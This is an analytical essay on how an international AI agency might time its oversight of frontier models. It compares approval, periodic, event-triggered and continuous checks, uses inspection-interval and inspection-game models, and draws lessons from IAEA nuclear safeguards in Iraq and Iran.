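# Point-in-time approval and continuous oversight in the design of an international AI agency

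## What an international AI agency would oversee, and when

An international AI agency is a proposed intergovernmental body that would set safety rules for artificial intelligence and check compliance with them. Its main concern would be frontier models, the general-purpose AI models that are at or near the highest capability of their time. A common objection is that a model can change after the agency approves it. Suppose the agency tests and approves a model on Monday, and the developer changes it on Friday. The approval still stands, but the evidence for it comes from a model that the developer no longer offers.

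Proposals for an international AI agency usually borrow from two existing organisations. Governments set up the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in 1957 to promote the peaceful use of nuclear technology, and its inspectors check that states do not divert civil nuclear material to weapons. This work, known as nuclear safeguards, consists of accounting, inspection and monitoring. In 2024 the IAEA applied safeguards for 190 states and carried out more than 3,000 checks in the field. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, sets standards for civil aviation and audits how well its 193 member states oversee safety and security. It examines each state's laws, resources and capacities, and leaves the oversight of airlines and airports to the state.

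No AI agency has comparable powers. Politicians still compare AI to nuclear technology. In September 2026, a candidate to lead the United Nations called for AI to be regulated similarly to nuclear weapons, according to AFP's *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026). In October, however, Vadim Kozyulin, a researcher at the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, said in Lenta.ru's *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили* (2026) that an AI counterpart to the IAEA is unlikely because the spread of the technology is so hard to control.

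That doubt concerns containment, which critics often confuse with the separate problem of test results going out of date. *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (Afina and Lewis, 2023) bases the containment argument on physics. A nuclear weapon needs special materials such as plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and inspectors can detect tiny traces of them. Software has no equivalent, so they argue that the IAEA's verification methods would fail. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear field, and found that critics of an "IAEA for AI" complain both that diffuse software is hard to monitor and that AI development outruns institutions. An agency could overcome the monitoring difficulty and still be too slow, since knowing where every model runs would not tell an inspector whether Monday's test results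 hold on Friday.

Both rules and evidence go out of date. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, warned that international standard-setting tends to be slow, while models at the frontier a year earlier were already outdated and widely available. Even continuous testing would achieve little if the agency measured models against outdated rules. Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues (2021), in *AI Certification*, advised certifiers to emphasise criteria of lasting value, such as ethics training for developers, and to adjust the technical criteria as the technology changes. This advice is sensible, but records of ethics training provide very little evidence about whether a new model is dangerous.

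### What can change after an approval

Arguments against one-off checks are often vague about how AI models change. In *Agile AI governance*, an article for the World Economic Forum's 2026 annual meeting, Banifatemi and Yee Amezaga called for moving from point-in-time audits to continuous monitoring, arguing that models shift through updates, contact with users and exposure to new data. The article gives no measurements of these shifts, and it presents as an example a monitoring platform from Cognizant, where Banifatemi is an executive. It also groups together changes that an overseer would have to detect in quite different ways.

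The most basic change is to the weights, the numbers that training produces and that make up a model. A developer may continue training on new data or may fine-tune the model, which means a shorter round of training on selected examples to alter particular behaviour. Both change the weights, so any ability or behaviour that the agency tested earlier may have changed too. In most current systems, ordinary use does not change the weights. The model responds differently across conversations because the text it receives differs or because the system has stored notes about the user.

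A developer can also change what a model does without touching its weights. Many models work under standing instructions, a text that the developer places ahead of each user's request and that an employee can rewrite in an afternoon. Connected tools usually matter more. Within days, a model that could only produce text may be given a web browser, an email account and permission to run the code it writes, so that its mistakes can delete files. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, observed that systems built on top of a large model can transform its capabilities, and concluded that those systems need regulation too. This is awkward for an agency because the builder is often a customer of the developer, and the firm that holds the approval may have changed nothing.

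Model safeguards are measures that limit what an AI model will do or who can use it. Some are trained into the model's weights, such as refusing requests for help with weapons. Others, such as filters that scan requests and answers, are separate programs that a developer can quickly loosen.

The computing power a model uses per answer is easier to overlook. With more computation, many models can work through a problem at greater length, or attempt it several times and keep the best result. A model whose weights haven't changed may then solve problems it failed in testing. Approval of such a model is close to meaningless unless it records how much computation the testers allowed.

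Access to a model can change even when nothing else does. A model that is acceptable for two hundred vetted biologists to use may not be acceptable for the public. Developers also use their own models before release (internal deployment), and an approval that takes effect only at release does not cover that period.

Most changes to an AI system are trivial, but an overseer needs to catch those that invalidate the evidence behind an earlier approval. The size of a change is a poor guide to whether it does so, since adding one tool may matter more than a month of further training.

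### Hosted models and published weights

How widely a change to a model spreads, and whether anyone can undo it, depend on how the developer supplies the model. A hosted model runs on computers the provider controls, and users send it requests over the internet without holding the weights. When the provider replaces the version on its servers, every user in every country can be on the new version at the next request. By contrast, when a car maker changes a design, the change affects only cars built afterwards. The provider of a hosted model can also restore the previous version, disconnect a tool or withdraw the model entirely.

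Nobody can withdraw published weights. Once a developer posts the file, anyone can download it, run it, fine-tune it and remove its safeguards, and deleting the original page does not affect the copies. Many people can do this because, as Trager and colleagues pointed out, running a model takes far less computing power than creating one. According to work on the control of computing hardware cited by Hatz, this risk has no direct nuclear parallel, and releasing weights could undermine controls on chips. Theft has much the same effect, because a hosted model then escapes its provider's control without being published. Trager and colleagues assumed that determined states can steal models.

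The Monday-and-Friday objection applies differently to hosted models and published weights. Checking a hosted model after approval is worthwhile because the provider can act on a bad result. Once weights are published, people unknown to the agency hold a changing set of altered copies, so approval is less durable than the unchanged original file suggests. The agency can use later checks to warn governments and users but can do little else with them, so most of the useful scrutiny has to come before publication.

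### Four timings and four objects

Words like "inspection" and "certification" run together two decisions: when an overseer looks, and what it looks at.

Oversight can be timed in four broad ways. Point-in-time approval is a decision that a model, firm or state meets a standard, based on evidence up to one date. Periodic inspection repeats the check at set intervals, whether or not anything has changed. Event-triggered control is a duty to report, test or seek approval when a defined event occurs, such as a release. Continuous oversight gives an overseer an ongoing flow of information and allows them to ask questions and act at any time.

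The objection that a system approved on Monday can be changed on Friday defeats point-in-time approval used on its own. It only weakens periodic inspection, since inspectors can examine the change at their next visit. Event-triggered control is vulnerable if the rules name the wrong events or the developer doesn't report the right ones. Continuous oversight avoids the objection in principle, but it requires staff and access to commercial secrets, and it still depends on somebody noticing what matters in the information collected.

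An international AI agency may examine a state (its laws and regulator), a developer (including how it builds, tests and changes its models), a facility (such as a data centre where models train or run), or a model. Cihon and colleagues found that AI certification concentrated on systems, individuals and organisations, and neglected the management of processes. This gap is notable because a developer's procedure for vetting changes is one of the few things that should remain in place as its models change.

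Any timing can go with any object. The table gives an invented example of each pairing.

| Object | Point-in-time approval | Periodic inspection | Event-triggered control | Continuous oversight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State | The agency certifies a new national AI law once | Auditors assess the national regulator every three years | A state that amends its AI law must undergo a fresh audit | The regulator shares its case files with the agency as they develop |
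| Developer | A firm receives a licence after one review of its testing methods | Auditors review those methods every year | A security breach at the firm starts an investigation | An outside evaluator has standing access to staff and systems |
| Facility | Inspectors approve a data centre before it opens | Inspectors count its chips twice a year | The operator reports any training run above a set size | Meters send data on power use to the agency day and night |
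| Model | The agency clears one version after one set of tests | Testers repeat the same tests every quarter | New training obliges the developer to retest before release | Automated tests run against the live model all the time |

"IAEA-style" and "ICAO-style" oversight each occupy several cells of such a table. IAEA inspectors visit facilities, but they do so to determine whether a state is keeping its commitments. The timing of IAEA oversight also varies. The IAEA says routine inspections may follow a schedule or come unannounced. Some oversight is triggered by events: a state must supply design information as soon as its authorities decide to build or modify a facility, and the agency may make a special inspection if it finds the state's information inadequate. Seals, cameras and remote monitoring cover the time between visits. The objection that inspectors come too seldom therefore applies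 to only one component of the IAEA model. In the ICAO model, the object of oversight, the state, is much more firmly fixed than the timing. Trager and colleagues note that, alongside its audits, ICAO can send governments mandatory requests for information.

Ho and colleagues ranked forms of monitoring by how intrusive they are. Self-reporting by states, as under the Paris climate agreement, was the least intrusive, followed by ICAO-style audits of states and then by the detection and inspection of large data centres, partly modelled on the IAEA. They expected more intrusive monitoring to be harder to agree on. The ranking helps in judging what governments might accept, but it is based mostly on what is overseen and does not specify when. A government might object less to a data centre inspection every five years than to a daily demand for its regulator's files.

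### Agencies that check states, and states that check firms

In a two-layer arrangement, the agency checks states and states check firms. Trager and colleagues proposed a version for AI, called jurisdictional certification, in which an International AI Organization would certify that a state regulates adequately but would not certify firms or AI projects. To enforce this, participating states would refuse imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified jurisdictions, and might refuse to sell those jurisdictions advanced chips. Similarly, in aviation, the US Federal Aviation Administration can already bar a country's airlines from operating in the United States if that country's oversight falls short of ICAO standards.

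This arrangement appeals to states with leading developers because it keeps foreign inspectors away from their companies' secrets. Trager and colleagues also expected national regulators to respond quickly to violations, since they deal with the firms directly. The arrangement shifts the Monday-and-Friday problem from the agency to the national regulator. A new version of a model does not invalidate a certificate about the quality of a state's regulator, but the regulator still has to choose among the same four timings, and the agency learns of Friday's change second-hand or not at all.

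Much then depends on whether the agency knows what regulators do in practice. ICAO describes the interpretation and implementation of its standards as a sovereign responsibility of state authorities, and an AI agency that followed this model could easily certify good laws that nobody enforces. The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, also evaluates whether authorities carry out their rules. That looks like the better precedent for AI, where a regulator could have an excellent statute but lack the technical staff to notice recent changes in the systems it oversees.

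A national layer does not rule out direct international inspection either. According to the IAEA, nuclear safeguards agreements require each state to run its own system of accounting for nuclear material, and the IAEA also sends its own inspectors. Trager and colleagues allowed for a milder version, in which the international body would monitor firms as a service to states that ask for it, chiefly to spare poorer countries the cost of building the capacity themselves.

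National oversight has to exist before anyone can audit it. On 29 September 2026, executives of the largest US AI companies signed a "morally binding" commitment at the White House. The commitment recommends internal controls and entrusts audits to the companies' own boards. Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, objected that it gives no public authority the power to receive reports or impose sanctions. On its own, the commitment would give an international agency no regulator to certify.

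## What theory says about how often to inspect

An overseer that relies on periodic inspection has to choose how often to inspect. Frequent reviews cost money and tie up scarce experts, while long gaps leave dangerous changes in place. Engineers face the same choice with equipment whose faults stay hidden, such as a standby generator that nobody runs until the power fails. Their standard calculation partly applies to AI.

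### A simple interval

Suppose a full review of a developer's models costs c. Dangerous changes occur at random, at a rate of m a year, and each does harm worth h a year until a review finds it and the developer reverses it. With a review every T years, reviews cost c/T a year. A dangerous change is equally likely to occur at any point between two reviews, so on average it lasts for half the interval, T/2. The textbook *Maintenance Theory of Reliability* gives the same average for undetected faults in machines. Harm then comes to mhT/2 a year, and the total yearly cost is

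c/T + mhT/2

A longer interval lowers the first term and raises the second. The total is lowest where the two are equal, which gives

T = √(2c/(mh))

The table uses invented numbers: a review costs $2 million, and each dangerous change does harm at a rate of $100 million a year. All amounts are in millions of dollars a year.

| Time between reviews | Cost of reviews | Total cost, one dangerous change a year | Total cost, four dangerous changes a year |
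|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 2 | 52 | 202 |
| About ten weeks | 10 | 20 | 50 |
| About five weeks | 20 | 25 | 40 |
| One week | 104 | 105 | 108 |

The best interval is about ten weeks with one dangerous change a year and about five weeks with four, because it varies with the inverse square root of the rate. The square root also reduces the effect of bad estimates. An overseer that misjudges the harm by a factor of four will choose an interval wrong by a factor of two, and its total cost will be 25% above the minimum. This tolerance is useful because nobody has good estimates of m or h for frontier models.

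The formula uses the rate of dangerous changes, m, and not the total number of changes. A developer that ships 52 updates a year therefore needs reviews no more often than one that ships two, if each ships one dangerous update a year. At the invented prices, a full review every week would be the best choice only if a developer made about 108 dangerous changes a year, or two a week. Weekly changes to AI models are therefore a weak argument for weekly inspection, though they are a good reason to sort changes quickly.

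Specialists in AI risk reached a similar view at a workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026). They discussed how often to update risk models, which estimate how AI might contribute to harms such as attacks by hostile groups. They did not settle on a frequency, but they generally agreed that substantive changes in the evidence should prompt an update, because a fixed schedule alone would be too slow in periods of rapid change and wasteful in quiet ones.

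Dangerous changes are hard to recognise. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes that every certificate list the conditions it rests on, such as the model version and safety settings, and define which changes are material, meaning large enough to require a new evaluation. Specialists have not yet agreed on that definition. Waiting for a visible change is also risky. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises a developer's promise to retest when a model gains meaningful new capabilities, because a jump in capability may already be too large for the developer's precautions by the time anyone notices it. It recommends frequent, regular testing. Scheduled inspections are therefore worth keeping as a backstop for changes that nobody flagged.

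### Reviews take time

The formula treats a review as instantaneous. Suppose instead, again with invented numbers, that a developer ships an update every week and a full review takes six weeks. An overseer that reviews every update must run six reviews at once. A team that does one at a time finishes eight or nine a year and covers about 17% of the updates. If it reviewed every update in order, it would end the first year with about 43 waiting, and those would take five more years to review.

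Six teams would clear the backlog, but each review would still take six weeks. By the time a team reported on one version, the developer would have shipped six newer ones, unless it held back every release until its review was finished.

Even at a sensible review interval, this delay can more than double expected harm. With one dangerous change a year and a review every ten weeks, the change waits about five weeks on average for the next review to start, and the result takes six more. Those six weeks raise expected harm from $10 million a year to about $21.5 million, and more frequent reviews would not shorten them.

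Cheaper and narrower tests look more promising. If a test cost $20,000 instead of $2 million and found the same dangers, it would justify inspecting ten times as often, or every three to four days with four dangerous changes a year. In practice it would find fewer dangers, but an overseer could still use it to pick out the updates that deserve a full review. One team could handle eight full reviews a year. *Frontier AI Auditing* similarly recommends checking each element of a developer's safety practices at a pace that matches how quickly it changes. But *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) warns that overly frequent audits bring "assurance fatigue" as well as rising costs.

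### When the developer has something to hide

A developer might deliberately make a dangerous change, such as loosening a filter to please a large customer, and reverse it before the inspectors arrive. Suppose this violation lasts two weeks and leaves no trace. One inspection a quarter, on an unpredictable date, catches it about 15% of the time, because the violation takes up two of the quarter's 13 weeks. If the developer knows the date, the inspection almost never catches it. Four unpredictable inspections a quarter, on independently chosen dates, raise the chance to about 49%. Four evenly spaced inspections on known dates still leave gaps of more than three weeks, long enough for a two-week violation.

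Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak (2022), in *Slippery Fish*, compared predictable and unpredictable inspections in a field experiment in Chile, where the government bans the sale of hake every September while the fish reproduce. Inspectors visited some markets on a predictable schedule and others unpredictably, and undercover shoppers working for the researchers tried to buy hake. Compared with markets that inspectors left alone, predictable visits cut the availability of illegal hake by 6 percentage points, an effect statistically indistinguishable from zero. Unpredictable visits cut it by 19 points.

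More frequent visits did no better than less frequent ones. They cut availability by 7 points, while less frequent visits cut it by 16, although the difference could be due to chance. The economists think sellers who saw more inspections learned the loopholes sooner. Some hid the fish in coolers, and others claimed to have frozen it before the ban. AI developers are very different from market traders, but they would probably learn from inspections too, because each visit shows a developer which tests the evaluators run.

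### Inspection games

Mathematicians have analysed inspection games since the 1960s, when the United States commissioned studies of arms control. In these games, an inspector with limited resources checks whether another party, the inspectee, obeys rules that it has some incentive to break. *Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 1995) surveys the field, which now extends to auditing and environmental monitoring.

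*Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) describes the simplest example, a ticket check. A passenger either pays the fare or travels without a ticket and risks a fine. If inspectors check everyone, everyone pays and the checks are a waste of money. If the inspectors then stop, passengers stop paying and checks become worthwhile again, so no fixed choice is stable for either side.

The game does have an equilibrium, in which neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone, but both sides have to randomise. Inspectors check a share of passengers equal to the fare divided by the fine, so that honest and dishonest travel cost the same on average. The share of passengers who dodge the fare equals the cost of a check divided by the fine, so that fines cover the cost of checks on average. In an invented example with a €3 fare, a €60 fine and a cost of €1.50 per check, inspectors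 check 5% of passengers, and 2.5% of passengers travel without paying.

Random checks therefore reduce cheating but don't eliminate it, and they work only if the penalty is large enough. If a developer saves more by skipping a safeguard than it would lose when caught, the inspection rate needed to deter it exceeds 100%, which no schedule can provide.

Real checks may be less random than they look. In Munich, the rate of ticket checks was close to the theoretical rate, yet the inspectors brought in only about half of what they cost. Avenhaus suggested that habitual fare dodgers recognised the inspectors before their tickets could be checked.

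An arms control treaty aims at full compliance, so Avenhaus gave a threshold for deterrence. If a state gains d from an undetected violation and loses b from a detected one, it will comply when the probability of detection is above d/(b + d). A single surprise inspection a quarter has a 15% chance of detecting the two-week violation, so it deters a developer only if the penalty is more than five and a half times the gain.

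A fixed quota of visits creates another weakness, since the inspectee can count them. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) gives a formula for how best to use a quota. Suppose an inspector has one visit to use over four quarters, the penalty for a detected violation equals the gain from an undetected one, and violations can be detected only in the quarter they occur. The inspector should then visit in the first quarter with a probability of one in five. If the visit remains unused, the probability should rise to one in four in the second quarter, one in three in the third, and certainty in the fourth. Even then, an inspectee can wait for the visit and violate the rules afterwards, which succeeds if the visit comes before the last quarter, as it does 60% of the time.

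An inspector benefits from announcing the odds of an inspection but not the dates. Von Stengel showed that if the inspector credibly commits to a random schedule, the inspectee obeys the rules for as long as inspections remain. An international AI agency should therefore avoid a known yearly quota, because a developer that has just had its last visit of the year knows it won't be inspected again until January.

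### When a known date does little harm

Surprise matters much less if a violation leaves traces. Nuclear material that an operator diverted in March is still missing in June, so the operator can only hope to delay detection. Avenhaus and Canty (2005) analysed this kind of contest in *Playing for time*. *Unannounced Interim Inspections*, a study for the European Commission by Avenhaus and Krieger (2010), calculates average detection times for a nuclear site that undergoes a thorough inspection at the end of each year.

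If the only inspection is at year-end, an operator would start cheating right after it and go undetected for 12 months. One extra visit during the year, if it never misses a violation, cuts this to six months when the operator can watch for the visit and then decide what to do. If the operator must plan in advance, the average is about four and a half months. With two extra visits, the figures are four months and about two and a half months.

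In the six-month case, the inspectors lose nothing by announcing the date. If they come at mid-year, that visit exposes cheating that began in January, and the year-end inspection exposes cheating that began just after the visit. Either way, the operator has cheated for six months before detection. Avenhaus and Krieger admitted it was surprising that a study of unannounced inspections ended by recommending announced ones.

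For AI, the value of surprise inspections depends on records. A developer may be able to loosen a filter for two weeks without leaving any sign of the change. But if its systems keep logs that the developer cannot alter, an inspector can still discover what happened, even on a visit announced months ahead.

Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz (2020), in *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews*, studied a regulator that wants to learn how good a firm's product is and also to keep the firm working on its quality. A regulator that only wants to learn should use periodic reviews, because a review soon after the last one adds little. Random inspections are best for incentives, because a firm that knows the date can make an effort just before it and slacken afterwards. When both aims matter, the regulator should leave the firm alone for a set time after each inspection and then inspect it at random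 times. For a frontier developer, that quiet period ought to be short, because its models change so fast that a review is soon out of date.

The best timing also depends on how reliably inspections detect neglect. Ball and Knoepfle (2023), in *Should the Timing of Inspections be Predictable?*, found that random inspections are the cheapest way to motivate somebody whose main task is to prevent a disaster, which is a fair description of safety work. If neglect often leaves no evidence, regular inspections are better, because an inspection soon after a pass is unlikely to give a different result. Self-reporting can also favour regular inspections. Wagner and Knoepfle (2021), in *Relational enforcement*, showed that a regulator can achieve the highest possible compliance by inspecting on a regular schedule and suspending inspections while a firm admits to a breach.

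An AI agency has reason to combine scheduled and unannounced inspections. It could schedule full reviews, which need preparation and the developer's help, and use short unannounced checks to confirm that the deployed model is still the one it reviewed.

### Harm that nobody can undo

The interval formula covers harm that stops once somebody finds the cause. Other harm is complete as soon as it happens, such as when a developer publishes the weights of a dangerous model. If each dangerous change causes a single loss H, the yearly cost is c/T + mH. The interval T then has no effect on the harm, so never reviewing minimizes the yearly cost.

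This result is correct for accidental harm, which only a check beforehand can prevent, such as a duty to obtain approval before release. The check is worthwhile if it costs less than H multiplied by the chance that it stops a dangerous change. Suppose four of 52 updates are dangerous, and a review costs $2 million per update and finds half of the dangerous ones. Reviewing every update in advance is then worthwhile if H is above $52 million, leaving aside the cost of delay. Inspections afterwards are useful only against deliberate harm, which the prospect of punishment may deter.

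*Timely inspection and deterrence* (2001) examines cases where an inspector must detect a violation within a "critical time". Avenhaus and Krieger traced the idea to the IAEA's conversion times, which estimate how long it takes to turn nuclear material into weapon parts. An inspector can guarantee timely detection only if the interval between inspections plus the length of a review fits within the critical time, even if the cost formula gives a longer interval. An overseer whose reviews take six weeks cannot meet a critical time of one month, however often it inspects.

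### Dangers that inspections miss

Inspections also miss dangerous changes. If each inspection has an independent 50% chance of finding a dangerous change, the change lasts one and a half intervals on average instead of half an interval. In the example with one dangerous change a year, the best interval falls from about ten weeks to about six.

The assumption that inspections are independent matters a great deal here. A test that fails to bring out a model's dangerous ability in March will probably fail in April for the same reason, so repeating it adds cost but little knowledge. It may be better to spend the money on a more accurate test. Avenhaus and Krieger found that one good inspection a year can match the detection time of two poorer ones. However, if a more sensitive test also produces false alarms, these leave honest parties worse off in Avenhaus's model, which makes honesty less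 attractive.

Some dangers have no test yet. Inspecting more often does not help against them, and the overseer cannot estimate m because it does not know what to count. *Inspection Procedures when Failure Symptoms Are Delayed* deals with faults that are found by inspection or, later, through symptoms. When no test measures a danger, the overseer has only symptoms to go on, which for AI may be accidents or reports from users. Research into new tests would then be a better use of money than more frequent inspections with the old ones.

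## What nuclear inspection shows

Since the 1970s, the IAEA has based how often it inspects on how quickly a state could turn its nuclear material into a weapon. Inspectors cannot physically stop a state from taking material out of a civil plant, so they aim to notice soon enough for other governments to respond.

### From bomb material to inspection dates

The calculation starts with the significant quantity, which is roughly the amount of material from which a state might be able to make one nuclear explosive, allowing for losses in manufacture. The 2022 edition of the IAEA *Safeguards Glossary* puts it at 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Uranium-235, the isotope that bomb makers need, makes up about 0.7% of natural uranium. Enrichment raises that share, and uranium counts as highly enriched from 20%. Below 20%, the significant quantity rises to 75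 kg of uranium-235, because a state would have to enrich the material further.

The IAEA is deliberately pessimistic when it estimates how long a state would need to turn nuclear material into weapon parts, which it calls the conversion time. It assumes that the state has already built the factories, rehearsed the process with substitute materials, and made and tested every other part of the bomb.

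The IAEA long defined detection time as the maximum time that should pass between a diversion and its discovery, and intended it to roughly match the conversion time. The IAEA then set timeliness goals, which determine how often inspectors check each kind of material. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (Cochran, 2005) compared these goals with the conversion times.

| Material | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
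|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium as metal | 7 to 10 days | One month |
| The same materials in chemical compounds or unused mixed fuel | 1 to 3 weeks | One month |
| The same materials inside used reactor fuel | 1 to 3 months | Three months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium, and thorium | 3 to 12 months | One year |

The inspection goal for plutonium metal allows too much time between visits. If inspectors come once a month, a state that removes metal the day after a visit could finish making weapon parts about three weeks before they return.

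Cochran, a physicist at the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, thought the conversion time for metal was realistic. He estimated that Los Alamos made the last uranium parts for the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less, and he found it puzzling that the inspection goal was a month. He also thought the significant quantities for plutonium and highly enriched uranium were about eight times too large. He noted that limited resources and resistance from member states kept inspections less frequent than the goals.

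Cochran's other complaint was that even a prompt alarm would come too late. Ten days is too short for IAEA staff to report to their board and for the board to report to the UN Security Council, let alone for diplomatic pressure to work. More frequent inspection cannot solve this. The remedy is to limit how much plutonium or highly enriched uranium states hold, so that they start further from a weapon.

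Frequent visits also don't help much where measurement is poor. Plants that extract plutonium from used fuel handle the material in bulk, and Cochran estimated that their accounts are typically off by 0.5% to 1% of the fuel they process. At a large commercial plant, a state could hide a significant quantity within that error in about a month.

The 2022 glossary gives the same conversion times that Cochran criticised. Its chapter on inspection concepts no longer lists the three goals, and it defines detection time more loosely, as an estimate of the time available to detect a step towards a weapon. But the IAEA still uses the one-month goal in practice, so Cochran's criticism of that goal still applies. In July 2025 the IAEA reminded Iran that the agency's goal for highly enriched uranium was one month and that a check was overdue, according to its *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic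 Republic of Iran* (2025).

### What inspectors missed in Iraq

Until the 1990s, the IAEA mainly checked the material that states had declared. Iraq belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, and it let inspectors check its declared material. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors with wider powers from the UN Security Council uncovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium. Some of the work took place at Tuwaitha, a research centre that IAEA inspectors had been visiting for years. They had checked the declared buildings there on schedule, but checking them far more often would not have exposed the secret work in the others.

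An AI agency could make the same mistake if it tested only the models that developers had declared. Even frequent tests would then miss a more capable model that a developer used internally without declaring it.

In 1993 the IAEA began a programme to check whether a state's declarations were complete as well as correct. The programme led to the Additional Protocol in 1997, an optional agreement under which a state declares more of its nuclear-related work and opens more places to inspectors. Inspectors can get access at 24 hours' notice, or at two hours' notice if they are already on the site for another inspection.

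Inspectors also began to wipe surfaces in and around nuclear plants and analyse the dust. An enrichment plant almost inevitably releases uranium particles, which show how far it has enriched the material. Marvin Miller, a specialist quoted by Cochran, thought this sampling had dramatically improved confidence that the IAEA would detect illicit production at declared plants. Sampling makes the timing of inspections less important, because the particles are still there when the inspectors arrive.

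Iraq also changed how the IAEA decides where and how often to inspect. Between 1988 and 1995 the agency had developed standard criteria for how often and how thoroughly to check each type of facility, which were the same for every state. In the early 2000s it began to write a separate approach for each state. Analysts identify plausible ways the state could obtain material for a weapon and direct inspections at the most important steps. They also consider the state's nuclear industry, the quality of its own accounting and its record of cooperation. The resulting plan covers a year, but the IAEA can revise it whenever new information comes in.

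If a state has an Additional Protocol in force and the IAEA finds no sign of diversion or secret activity, the agency can conclude that all of the state's nuclear material remains in peaceful use. It may then reduce checks at some facilities. The IAEA has been moving away from inspecting every state on a fixed calendar for more than two decades, so critics who reject an "IAEA for AI" because it would inspect this way are objecting to the agency's older system.

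In a study of nuclear safeguards culture, Bytchkov and Carlson (2024) concluded that the changes after 1991 had made safeguards much more effective and efficient. But a system that treats states differently invites complaints of bias. The IAEA responds to these by using a closed list of six factors and by not judging whether a state intends to build a weapon. An AI agency would need a similar defence if it inspected one country's developers more often than another's.

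### Between the visits

Much of what the IAEA knows comes from equipment that works while inspectors are away. A seal does not prevent anyone from opening a container, but it shows whether somebody has. If the seal is intact, inspectors can rely on their earlier measurement of the contents. Cameras record movements around stores and reactors. Unattended instruments count fuel as it leaves a reactor or monitor the reactor's power, and some send their data to the IAEA remotely. The agency calls the resulting unbroken record "continuity of knowledge".

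Surprise inspections make that record harder to falsify. An operator who has removed material might borrow a replacement from another plant during an inspection, or replace real fuel assemblies with dummies. Both take preparation, so the IAEA conducts some random inspections at short notice. It can also inspect several facilities at once to prevent operators from borrowing material between them.

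Other checks start with an event, such as a state's report that it plans to modify a facility. For each facility, the IAEA also keeps a list of essential equipment, meaning items that may affect what the facility can do and how much material it holds.

This list suggests a practical way to define a material change in AI. An agency could agree with each developer on a list of components that affect what a model can do, such as its weights, connected tools, filters and computing power per answer. The developer would have to report any planned change to these components. This rule would require reports of many trivial changes, but it would be easier to enforce than a general duty to report whatever the developer considers important.

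The IAEA relies heavily on equipment. In 2025 it carried out nearly 3,000 checks in the field in 191 states, maintained nearly 1,400 cameras, verified more than 24,000 seals and acquired more than 2,800 commercial satellite images, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). The IAEA reported that its checks in 2024 covered more than 1,300 facilities and other locations. In 2023 inspectors spent over 14,000 days in the field, according to Nuclear Engineering International. These figures suggest that the average location is checked a little over twice a year, and that each check takes four or five days of an inspector's time. The frequency varies widely, with some plants visited every month and others hardly at all.

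### Iran and the loss of continuous monitoring

The most ambitious test of continuous monitoring was the 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six world powers. Iran agreed to enrich uranium to at most 3.67% and to stockpile at most 300 kg of it. It let the IAEA install instruments that continuously measured enrichment levels and put cameras in the workshops that made centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium. Iran also began to apply the Additional Protocol.

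The limits made the monitoring more useful. They were meant to keep Iran's "breakout time", the time it would need to build a weapon after deciding to do so, at around a year. Governments would then have had time to act even if an alarm came a month late, which largely answers Cochran's complaint about diplomacy.

The United States left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018, and Iran began to exceed the deal's limits the next year. In February 2021 Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol and ended inspectors' access to the centrifuge workshops. Cameras kept recording for a time, but Iran withheld the footage. In June 2022 it removed 27 of the IAEA's cameras, along with other monitoring equipment. Inspectors still visited the enrichment plants and measured the uranium there, but they could no longer tell how many centrifuges Iran was making elsewhere.

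Later visits may not repair a gap in monitoring. Inspectors can weigh uranium again if Iran presents it to them, but without reliable records they cannot establish how many centrifuges a workshop produced while it was unmonitored. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026) says that the agency cannot provide any information on Iran's current inventory.

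On 13 June 2025 Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites, and the United States joined nine days later. The IAEA stopped its inspections when the attacks began and withdrew its staff by the end of the month. In July Iran passed a law suspending cooperation. The IAEA estimated that Iran then had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60%, enough for about ten significant quantities. The material was in a chemical compound, for which the IAEA's conversion time is one to three weeks.

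Iran's newest enrichment plant shows what happens when a duty to report comes too late. In 2021 Iran stopped giving the IAEA early notice of new plants. It declared a plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025, and the IAEA planned to inspect it the next day, but the bombing began that day. Seventeen months later the agency still did not know the plant's exact location or whether it held nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

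Efforts to restore inspections have largely failed. After an agreement in Cairo in September 2025, inspectors returned to some undamaged sites, but Iran ended the agreement that November. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, and the IAEA stopped work a second time. An interim US-Iranian accord in June provided for IAEA supervision (Yamaguchi and Gambrell 2026, *IAEA chief confirms inspections of Iran nuclear sites*). The agency's head, Rafael Grossi, said inspectors would first check whether their seals were intact and whether any material was missing (Kelly 2026, *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says*).

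By 19 November 2026, Iran had still not let inspectors into the bombed sites. The only inspections in the previous quarter were at the undamaged Bushehr power plant, according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026). By then, a check that the IAEA aims to make every month was about 16 months overdue.

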